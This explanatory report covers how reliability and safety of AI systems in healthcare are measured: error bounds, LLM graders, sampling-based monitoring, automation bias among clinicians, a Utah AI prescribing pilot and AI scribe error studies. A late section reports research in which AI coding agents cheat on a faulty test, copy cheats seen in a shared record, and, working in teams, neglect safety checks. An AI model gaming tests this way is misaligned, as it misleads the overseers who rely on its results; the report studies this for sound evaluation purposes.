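The overall reliability score excludes the risk figure so that good results elsewhere cannot hide rare but severe failures. But the risk figure is itself an average, in which four tasks with minor violations count the same as one with a major violation. Misfiling a folder in each of four tasks could therefore count the same as deleting an archive in one. An organisation that cares about its worst errors should count them separately.

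### Equal accuracy and unequal safety

Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, which takes seconds to fix, while the other sometimes permanently deletes shared documents. An accuracy test would give them the same score, even though any office would prefer the first.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B both had an accuracy of 93.9%. Qwen chose an answer that could seriously harm a patient on 3 of 200 questions (1.5%), and Llama did so on 8 (4.0%). Chance alone could produce a gap of five questions, so the result does not establish that Qwen is safer, but it shows that accuracy does not measure how often a model's answers could cause serious harm.

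The study, from May 2026, tested 34 models that anyone can download on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had labelled each possible answer according to whether acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. One question describes a newborn whose chest X-ray points to scimitar syndrome, a malformation of the blood vessels of the lung. One wrong answer counts as a high-risk error because it would lead surgeons to plan a different operation. Another names an overlapping condition and is not counted as high-risk, since it would not by itself change the treatment.

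Every model answered every question under six conditions. In the "closed-book" condition, the model received only the question. "Clean evidence" added a short explanation that the radiologist wrote to support the correct answer, and "conflicting evidence" added one distracting sentence to that explanation. The two retrieval conditions added material from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, using either a single search or a multi-step agentic process that produced a report. The last condition filled the model's input with as much retrieved text as would fit. The table gives averages over the models. "Confidently dangerous" answers are wrong, risky and stable across repeated attempts at the same question.

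| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Confidently dangerous | Share of errors that were high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 45% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 44% |
| Conflicting evidence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 47% |
| Single-search retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 40% |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 47% |
| Maximum text | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 41% |

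The title seems to overstate the divergence, based on the last column, which is calculated from the study's figures. Between 40% and 47% of errors were high-risk in all six conditions, so high-risk errors mostly rose and fell with total errors. The exception is the step from single-search to agentic retrieval, where accuracy rose by 2.1 points but so did high-risk errors, by 0.7 points.

Even that rise depends on four questions, which together account for more than the whole increase. On one of them, the share of models making a high-risk error rose from 18% with the single search to 100% with the agentic report. All the models received the same report, so a misleading one could cause errors in all of them. Accuracy was therefore a fair guide to safety when conditions differed greatly, but a poor one for choosing between two similar set-ups, which is the choice a buyer usually faces.

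Clean evidence produced by far the largest improvement, but whoever wrote it knew the right answer. This result shows how well models can use ideal information, and no hospital can expect its search software to provide information that good. The study also used text questions with fixed answers, so its error rates do not apply to reading scans or writing reports.

Repeating a question did little to reveal high-risk errors. The researchers measured confidence by asking the same question up to 20 times and checking how often the answer stayed the same. Confidence averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors in the closed-book condition, and 96.8% and 93.0% with agentic retrieval. In a separate test with eight models, taking the most common answer from repeated runs changed average accuracy and high-risk errors by less than one percentage point.

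### Long runs of tasks and rare failures

A system that succeeds on 95% of tasks sounds reliable, but over 20 independent tasks the chance that all succeed is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Suppose an agent carries out 20 steps in a row, any one of which can spoil the result. To have a 95% chance of completing all 20, it must succeed on 99.7% of individual steps.

The opposite problem is to work out a failure rate from a test with no failures. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*, or roughly *e*^(−*qn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

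$$e^{-qn}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

To show that a scribe makes fewer than one serious error per 10,000 notes, a hospital needs to check about 30,000 representative notes and find no serious errors. If it finds one, it needs about 47,000 notes. A pilot of 2,000 notes with no serious errors can show only that the rate is below one in 667. A hospital group that produces 5 million notes a year could still have up to 7,500 serious errors annually at that rate.

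Even 30,000 clean trials say less about the future than one might hope. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use Bayesian statistics, which combine the test results with a prior, a mathematical statement of what the assessor believed before the test. In the simplest version, the prior is a beta distribution with two parameters, α and β, which act roughly like earlier successes and failures. After a large number *n* of clean trials, the chance that the next *m* are also clean is approximately

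$$\left(\frac{n}{n+m}\right)^{\beta}$$

After a hospital has seen 30,000 clean notes, the chance that the next 30,000 will also be clean is only 50% if β = 1 and 12.5% if β = 3. The test results are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assessor's beliefs before the test.

The researchers deal with this by using a range of priors and reporting the range of answers, a method called imprecise probability. A hospital whose prior allows any β from 1 to 3 would report a range of 12.5% to 50%. A range is less satisfying than a single number, but it prevents an assessor from choosing a prior to get a reassuring answer.

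Their full method also pools evidence from related kinds of task, so results from one kind inform the estimate for another. This helps when there are few tests of each kind, but it can mislead when a group with few tests differs from the others. For example, the estimate for a handful of notes from visits with an interpreter could end up close to the average for all visits, even if those notes contain more errors. An assessor should therefore also look at the unpooled figures for any group in which errors are likely to be more common.

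### What breaks these sums

**Dependent trials.** The calculations assume independent results, but a scribe's errors can cluster around particular speakers. This makes 300 notes from one doctor much less informative than 300 notes from 300 doctors. Survey statisticians approximate the effective number of trials as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where *m* is the number of notes per doctor and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same doctor. If 100 doctors supply 300 notes each and *ρ* is 0.1, then 30,000 notes are worth about 970. The bound weakens from one in 10,000 to about one in 320.

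Dependence can also raise or lower the 36% figure for 20 tasks. The share of runs without failures could be as high as 95% if all the failures happen in the same runs, or as low as zero if each happens in a different run. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their method to tasks that each start in a new session, because an agent's memory links one task to the next.

Different models' errors are not independent either. Wind and colleagues combined Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1 by majority vote. With single-search retrieval, each model was wrong on about 13% to 15% of questions. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on about 0.2% of questions, but they chose the same wrong answer on 9.0%.

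**Changed inputs.** A hospital that pilots an AI scribe in its outpatient clinics and then extends it to the emergency department has few trials relevant to the new setting, even if the pilot was large. Small changes to the input can also make a model less reliable. In the radiology study, one distracting sentence raised high-risk errors by about a third, while accuracy fell by only 1.6 points.

Error-free trials are evidence about the model version that was tested. A hospital that checks 500 notes a week needs 60 weeks to check 30,000, and the supplier may well update the model several times in that period. After each update, the hospital has to restart the count unless there is good reason to think the update cannot affect the errors in question. Few hospitals could check that many notes for every version, so for rare errors they will usually have to rely on weaker evidence, such as comparing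 the old and new versions on the same difficult cases.

**Wrong answer keys.** Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. The models were significantly more accurate on the corrected set, and confident right answers no longer counted as confident mistakes.

### When another LLM does the grading

People cannot read 30,000 notes cheaply, so testers often use an LLM to grade them. Let *s* be the share of real errors that the grader catches and *f* the share of correct outputs that it wrongly flags. If the true error rate is *q*, the grader reports a rate of

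$$q_{\text{reported}} = sq + f(1-q)$$

If a grader catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of good notes, then among 30,000 notes with three serious errors, it flags about three real errors and 300 good notes. The reported error rate is about 100 times the true one. One can solve the equation for *q*, but at such low rates a slightly wrong value of *f* ruins the result. The practical remedy is to have people check every flagged note, about 300 here instead of 30,000.

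Missed errors are harder to deal with because nobody reads the notes that the grader passes. If the grader catches only half of all errors, 30,000 clean verdicts show a rate below one in 5,000, not one in 10,000. In general the bound is 3/(*sn*), where *s* is the share of errors the grader catches and *n* is the number of notes it checks. Testers can estimate *s* by inserting known errors into notes and counting how many the grader finds, but the estimate holds only for errors like the inserted ones. A grader that catches nearly all wrong doses may still miss omissions, which LLM checkers have detected at rates near chance. If the grader resembles the model it is grading, both may misread the same passage.

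Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether agents had broken rules, which they list as a limitation. Their accuracy figures are more trustworthy because τ-bench compares the final state of a database with the correct one and GAIA compares short answers with a key. Mechanical checks like these are preferable to an LLM's judgment where they are possible, as with a refund amount.

Human graders also disagree. In the clinical study, one radiologist labelled 33% of the answers high-risk and a second labelled 69% high-risk. They agreed on about 60% of the answers. The second radiologist accepted 269 of the first's 289 high-risk labels and added many more, so they disagreed mostly about the threshold for high risk. A hospital that reports "2.6% high-risk errors" should say who set the threshold and how.

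### Monitoring a live system by sampling

After launch, a hospital can draw a random sample of outputs every day, have people compare them with the recordings, and track the error rate. A control chart, a standard tool in factories, raises an alarm when the rate in a sample of *m* outputs exceeds

$$\bar p+3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{m}}$$

where *p̄* is the usual rate. If 5% of notes normally contain some minor error and reviewers check 1,400 notes a week, the limit is about 6.7%. A rise to 8% would usually trigger the alarm within a week.

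Serious errors are much harder to track. In the earlier example, an update raises a scribe's serious error rate from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If the hospital group checks 200 of its almost 14,000 notes a day, reviewers would expect to find 0.2 serious errors in ten days at the old rate and two at the new one. If the group investigates whenever a ten-day period contains two or more, it will have a false alarm about once every 19 months. But it has only a 59% chance of noticing the change in the first ten days, during which the scribe makes about 140 serious errors.

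Sampling some notes more heavily helps. If visits with an interpreter make up 1% of the total, a simple random sample of 200 notes contains about two of them. The hospital can instead check 50 a day and correct for this by weighting each group's error rate by its share of all notes:

$$\hat p = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h$$

Here *N_h* is the number of notes in group *h* and *N* is the total number of notes. The same approach works for notes that contain drug doses or allergies.

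Even a well-designed sample can miss some failures. A two-hour fault affects few of the notes in that day's sample. Reviewers who read only the finished note cannot tell that it omits the chest pain the patient mentioned. A sample of outputs also leaves out letters that an agent should have sent but did not, so the hospital has to compare the list of letters with the list of patients. Staff reports can reveal such failures, but the number of reports depends on how busy and how trusting the staff are.

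Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for warning signs such as unusual patterns in an agent's calls to other software. This covers every run, not only a sample, but the organisation still has to set a threshold for raising an alarm. If the threshold is too low, staff learn to ignore the alarms, and if it is too high, harmful actions get through.

### Are more capable models reliable enough?

Current models are far from perfectly accurate on realistic tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability separately from accuracy. They accept that a model that was always right would not need separate reliability tests, because it would also be consistent. Over the 24 months of releases they studied, accuracy rose steadily, but their overall reliability score rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly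 because larger models know more ways to attempt a task.

That score probably makes progress look slower than it was for many users. Its consistency component measures whether an agent takes the same actions in the same order and uses a similar amount of computing each time, neither of which matters to a customer who receives the correct refund. The score also leaves out safety, where the newest models did much better. They broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and the most common remaining violation was wrong charges or refunds. The study is therefore better evidence that progress is uneven than that reliability has stalled. It tested only one agent design on each set of tasks and included no models newer than May 2026.

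In the radiology study, DeepSeek-R1 answered 88.4% of questions correctly without added evidence and made high-risk errors on 5.5%. The much smaller Qwen-3-4B answered 68.9% correctly and made high-risk errors on 13.5%. Just under half of each model's errors were high-risk, so the stronger model's errors were fewer but no milder. Across models and conditions, confidence in wrong answers was about 0.4 points higher for each additional point of accuracy. The errors that remain with the stronger model will therefore be at least as hard for a doctor to spot.

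Whether a model is reliable enough depends on the task and on who checks the result. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to a programmer who reviews its work, but it would be unacceptable for sending payments unattended. Better models can meet stricter requirements, but proving that they do takes more testing. A hospital would need about 300,000 notes with no serious errors to show by testing alone that a new AI scribe makes fewer than one such error per 100,000 notes.

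## When human review works as a safeguard

Organisations that don't fully trust a model usually have a person check its work. Doctors sign the notes that an AI scribe drafts, and bank staff approve letters before they go out. The protection this gives depends on the share of faults the person catches, which can be low.

### In the loop, on the loop, and approval in name only

A human in the loop approves each output before anyone uses it, as a doctor does when signing each note. A human on the loop monitors a system that acts by itself and can intervene, as a clerk does when watching outgoing payments with the power to halt them. The clerk is on the loop only if there is time to halt a payment before it becomes final. If payments become final within seconds and the clerk checks the screen once an hour, the clerk can only report the loss.

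Human approval is nominal when the system requires it but the reviewer stops almost none of the faults. A clerk who approves 600 refunds an hour has six seconds for each and will probably accept whatever appears. But a high approval rate does not prove that review is nominal, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of the drafts from a model that is right 99.5% of the time. The organisation can test the reviewer by adding drafts with known faults to the queue and counting how many the reviewer stops. With 50 planted faults and a true catch rate of 30%, the estimate would usually be within 13 percentage points of the true rate.

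### What a reviewer needs

Effective review requires time, information, skill, independence and the power to stop the action.

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, or 72 minutes a day at 16 patients. The same review reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were so common in those notes that reviewers had good reason to look closely.

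Reviewers also need the source material, especially to find omissions. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a test of AI summaries of patients' records, found that missing information was the main problem. It suggests giving physicians a way to check summaries against the original notes.

In one small case, whether review caught an error depended on the physician's skill. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote discharge notes from LLM drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in. One fabrication is not enough to estimate how often physicians catch such errors. An audit of 50 drafts also found six omissions, but physicians who wrote the notes by hand left out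 the same items 58% of the time, so most of the omissions were probably unimportant.

Reviewers are independent if they can form their own view and lose nothing by disagreeing with the machine. A claims clerk whose manager counts approvals per hour is not independent, because every rejection hurts the clerk's numbers. A reviewer's power to stop the action may also be limited in practice if the clinic can no longer run without its AI scribe.

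### "A person checks it, so it is safe"

Written out in full, the reasoning is:

1. A person examines every output before it can do harm.
2. The person recognises the faulty ones.
3. The person corrects or stops them.
4. Whatever still gets through is rare and mild enough to accept.

The share of faults caught, *c*, is the product of three probabilities:

$$c = P(\text{examines}) \times P(\text{recognises} \mid \text{examines}) \times P(\text{corrects} \mid \text{recognises})$$

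Suppose doctors properly examine 90% of faulty draft notes, recognise the fault in 60% of those and correct 95% of the faults they recognise. They would then correct about 51% of all faults. Making notes easier to correct could raise this to 54% at most. Better access to the recording might help much more, because recognising faults is the weakest step.

If a share *q* of drafts is faulty, the share still faulty after review is

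$$q_{\text{after}} = q(1-c)$$

If 2% of a model's draft notes are faulty and doctors catch 80% of those, 0.4% of notes remain faulty. If the hospital then buys a better model, with 0.5% faulty drafts, and its doctors relax and catch only 30% of them, 0.35% of notes remain faulty. The new model produces a quarter as many faulty drafts, but the number of faulty notes in the record falls by only an eighth, from 20,000 to 17,500 a year for a hospital group that produces 5 million notes a year. If doctors caught fewer than 20% of the new model's faulty drafts, more faulty notes would reach the record than with the old model.

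The fall from 80% to 30% is an assumption, but there is reason to expect some decline because reviewers find faults less often, in about one draft in 63 with the old model and one in 667 with the new one. The doctors still remove 7,500 faulty notes a year, though managers may reasonably wonder whether the time is well spent. If the doctors had kept catching 80% of faulty notes, only 5,000 would remain.

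Safety also depends on which faults reviewers miss. A reviewer who catches 30% of faults, including nearly all the dangerous ones, may be a better safeguard than one who catches 80%, mostly typing errors.

### Experiments on clinicians who use LLMs

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes between following wrong advice and failing to act because the AI didn't suggest it. Most experiments test whether people follow wrong advice, because it is easier to insert a wrong answer than to measure what a doctor would have noticed without the AI.

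*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

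Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower with flawed advice.

The trial somewhat overstates the harm of bad advice because it had no group without AI. On three cases, physicians in the flawed group received wrong advice in place of correct advice, so some of the 14 points may reflect the loss of correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that included a baseline without AI. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect support made them significantly less accurate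 than they were with no support. Bad advice can therefore do harm beyond the loss of correct advice, although the simulation concerns AI support in general rather than language models specifically.

*Augmentation or erosion* describes the experiment with the largest effect, a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues that did not use an LLM. In it, 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

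| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In these experiments, 30% to 50% of the relevant cases contained planted errors, far more than a hospital would tolerate in a product. Such frequent errors might have made doctors suspicious, in which case their catch rates in ordinary work would be even lower. But doctors may also take more care with a real patient than with a written case.

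*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found less cause for concern. It tested a chatbot used before specialist consultations and checked whether physicians had simply adopted its content. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, and the two groups did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence of how physicians handle wrong advice, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the physicians would have done anyway.

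### Complacency and loss of skill

Complacency makes review fail at an earlier step than automation bias does, because a complacent reviewer barely examines the output, whereas a biased one examines it and defers to it. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026), an article in the trade paper American Banker, reports that bank leaders and industry observers are starting to worry about workers who miss the mistakes of models that are usually right. The article doesn't measure how often this happens. Banks are well placed to do so because they could plant faulty cases in a fraud analyst's queue, and US bank examiners already have a framework that considers the degree of human oversight.

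Loss of skill would weaken review more slowly, but the evidence that LLMs cause it is weak. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* notes that the papers warning of premature acceptance, especially by less experienced learners, rely on viewpoints and surveys. It also cites experimental evidence that structured help from an LLM can improve immediate diagnostic performance, while its convenience may lead trainees to think of fewer possibilities themselves.

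There is better evidence that less skilled people make worse reviewers. Experience helped in the mammography experiment, and *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that more advanced training had a marked protective effect (odds ratio 0.09). The sample was small, and the residents read text descriptions instead of images. Comparing juniors with seniors cannot show that anyone has lost a skill, but it suggests that a hospital may end up with worse reviewers if its junior doctors never acquire the skill because the model always writes the first draft.

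### Which remedies worked

Training alone was not enough in the Pakistani trial, where flawed advice lowered physicians' scores even though all of them had been trained. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so how much the training helped is unknown.

Physicians reviewing an LLM's recommendations did better in one trial when they also saw signals of how reliable those recommendations were. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating of three LLMs from different families. The physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95%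 confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The interval is wide, and the trial cannot show which cue helped because the physicians received both together. The planted errors may also have been easier for the three LLMs to detect than natural ones. Different models sometimes make the same mistake, as in the radiology test by Wind and colleagues, and the traffic light may then show green for a wrong answer.

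Results on explanations conflict. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. A control group worked without an LLM, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Advice from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no LLM (95% interval) |
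|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% for the top one | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Step-by-step reasoning may help physicians identify and correct the model's errors, as the researchers conclude, but the step-by-step advice was also correct in one more case out of 20 than the plain diagnosis. Radiologists who simply followed the advice would have gained five percentage points, most of the 7.2-point gap between the two groups. The medical education review reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Buyers should therefore not treat explanations as a safety feature until testing with wrong explanations shows that they improve safety.

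### Utah's acne prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The system analyses images, so at least part of its work differs from an LLM's, but the pilot's staged review would suit a language model equally well. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company's plan.

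| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None stated |

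The physicians are in the loop in stage 1 and on the loop afterwards. In stage 2, a patient could use the wrong cream for a week before a physician notices. That is tolerable for most topical treatments but would not be for a blood thinner. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, non-topical medicines go to the company's clinicians.

To reach the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Five disagreements in 100 cases would be consistent with a true disagreement rate from about 2% to 11%. Automation bias may also inflate the agreement, because the physicians review a prescription that the AI has already chosen. The agreement would be more convincing if they prescribed before seeing the AI's choice.

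Suppose the pilot reaches 500 patients without a serious adverse event. A problem that affects one patient in 50 would almost certainly have appeared by then. By the 3/*n* bound, the rate of serious events would be below 0.6%, or about one in 167. If the 500 include the first 100 patients, whose prescriptions two physicians could block, only 400 cases test the AI's own decisions, and the bound rises to 0.75%.

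A reaction that affects one patient in 5,000 would have a 90% chance of not appearing among 500 patients. A clean record would also be poor evidence about new groups, such as the patients aged 13 and over whom Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes to include. He told KSL that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests were better for finding rare prescribing mistakes, but they could not show how patients would react to treatment.

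Stage 3 relies heavily on patients to notice problems. If the system issued 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians would routinely read 100. A fault in 1% of prescriptions would affect about ten patients a month, and there would be a 37% chance that physicians read none of the faulty prescriptions. Weekly check-ins with patients should reveal a burning rash but are less likely to reveal that the system mistook another skin condition for acne, unless the treatment clearly fails.

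Nolla's 12-month agreement with Utah, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), gives the company reasons to take care. It makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring, bars it from disclaiming liability for harm from the AI's outputs in its terms of use, and specifies that the state does not endorse the product. At the minimum stage lengths, up to nine of the 12 months could fall in stage 3.

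Utah's earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, suggests the state does not rush the stages. After about three months, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Doctronic graded each disagreement between its AI and clinicians by risk, and put none above "minor-to-moderate". These grades are more informative than an agreement rate, which counts minor and dangerous disagreements equally.

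That pilot also led to a dispute over who can stop such a system. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state's Medical Licensing Board argued that it was best placed to judge whether renewals met the standard of care. The AI policy office declined to suspend the pilot and found the platform safe. The office may well have been right, but it was not an independent reviewer, because it had granted the exemption that allowed the pilot.

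### Whether other models can do the checking

A language model can review every output without the boredom that affects human reviewers. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* found that an LLM's ratings of answers to surgical patients' questions closely approximated physicians' ratings. It also warns that such judges may favour their own output and make correlated errors when one AI system evaluates another.

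Suppose a model misses 20% of faulty drafts and the doctors who read after it miss 70%. If they miss faults independently, 14% of faulty drafts get past both. If the doctors also miss every fault the model misses, 20% get past both, and the doctors' review adds nothing. If 0.5% of drafts are faulty to begin with, the final share would be 0.07% or 0.10%, well below the 0.35% left when doctors check alone. A model is therefore attractive as a second check for faults it can find, such as wrong doses, but it would help much less with omissions, which LLM checkers tend to miss.

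Checking can also change how other agents behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in a record that other agents could read, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) cheated too. In a separate experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

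The reviewer still caught cheats very well. If it caught the copied cheats equally well, about 0.2% of submissions would be undetected cheats. But a weaker check elsewhere would face many more cheats than if the same agents worked alone. An organisation could keep rejected work out of the shared record, or have an honest agent post a warning early. A warning reduced cheating to 20% when nobody had labelled the cheat as accepted, but cheating was still 82% when the record already showed it as accepted.

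Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while most of the OpenAI agents copied such cheats. Vaid cautions that this ranking of the models may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test.

Review can also fail because nobody takes responsibility for the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single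 agent. For two older models, the gap was 5 points or less.

The researchers tried pairing reviewers with programmers, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review the work. None of these reliably closed the gap between single agents and teams, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often and fixed fewer of the harms they discovered. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours knowing how each run had ended, which may have led it to find more neglect in the bad runs.

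The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and able to change any file. It restored sepsis teams to the level of single agents. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, it came within a few points of that level for every model except Opus 4.6. Because safety conflicted with the other goals, the lower safety scores partly reflect a choice to save money or attract readers rather than an inability to find faults. A hospital that uses several agents should still give one of them, or preferably a person, the job of testing the finished result and the authority to hold it back.

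## Errors that harm patients and how healthcare checks for them

An error that gets past review harms a patient when someone acts on it, or fails to act because of it. If an AI scribe records an aspirin allergy that the patient doesn't have, the error does no harm until a doctor withholds aspirin because of it, perhaps years later and in another hospital. Who could still stop the error at that point depends on what the hospital, the insurer or the patient is using the model for.

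### Notes drafted from consultations

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted errors sentence by sentence for the scribe vendor Tortus AI. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations, using 18 different set-ups. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

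| | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 191 (1.47% of note sentences) | 1,712 (3.45% of transcript sentences) |
| Share that were major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The paper stresses that fabrications were more likely than omissions to be major. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major fabrications by more than three to one. A hospital that checks its drafts only for false statements would therefore miss most of the major errors.

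The 1.47% fabrication rate is per sentence. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if fabrications were distributed at random, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. That is close to the 31.3% of notes in which Fox and colleagues found an error, although the two studies counted different things. A buyer who compares one vendor's rate per sentence with another's rate per note may see a twentyfold difference between products that perform about equally well.

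Changes to the instructions could greatly reduce or increase errors. One set-up produced no major omissions in 25 notes, but the team had refined its instructions on the same 25 consultations, and finding none in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate of one note in eight. When the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list, it made 25 major fabrications and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 in a set-up without that step.

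In real clinics, AI scribes also make errors about who said what. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. The 31 volunteer physicians produced 7,545 notes with a scribe and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and real information in the wrong place or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. One draft attributed a spouse's anxiety medication to the patient. Another told the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, though the physician had not proposed it.

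Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm. The physicians judged from memory, without a recording, so they probably missed some omissions. They left 14.9% of the 960 drafts with editing data unchanged. If serious errors were as common in unchanged drafts as in the others, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered the record with a serious error and no edits. The real number may be lower, because physicians correct the errors they notice, or higher, because a physician who fixes one sentence can overlook an error in the next.

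Doctors' own notes also contain errors and omissions. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that counted one error and four omissions per note, which is worse than their best language-model set-ups achieved. The comparison is rough because the counts come from different studies.

### Summaries of the record

A wrong note becomes more dangerous when other documents repeat it. Suppose a scribe wrongly records in March that a patient has diabetes, as one of the drafts at Davis did. By September the diagnosis appears in a referral letter, a pre-operative assessment and a discharge summary, each repeating it from the document before. A model that summarises the record now puts diabetes on the first line, because the record mentions it four times without contradiction, even though all four mentions come from the same mistake.

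If each of four readers had a 30% chance of questioning the diagnosis, there would be a 76% chance that at least one of them did. In practice, a reader's chance of questioning it probably falls with each copy, because a diagnosis that several colleagues have recorded looks better established. Deleting the sentence from the March note doesn't remove it from the letters, so to undo the error the hospital has to know which documents drew on the note. Few summaries record this. A summary that links each statement to its original source and date would at least show the reader that every mention of the diagnosis comes from one draft.

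Omissions have a different effect in a summary of a patient's record than in a single note. If the summary leaves out a reaction to a contrast dye, the reaction is still somewhere in the record, but a doctor who reads the summary instead is unlikely to know about it before the next scan.

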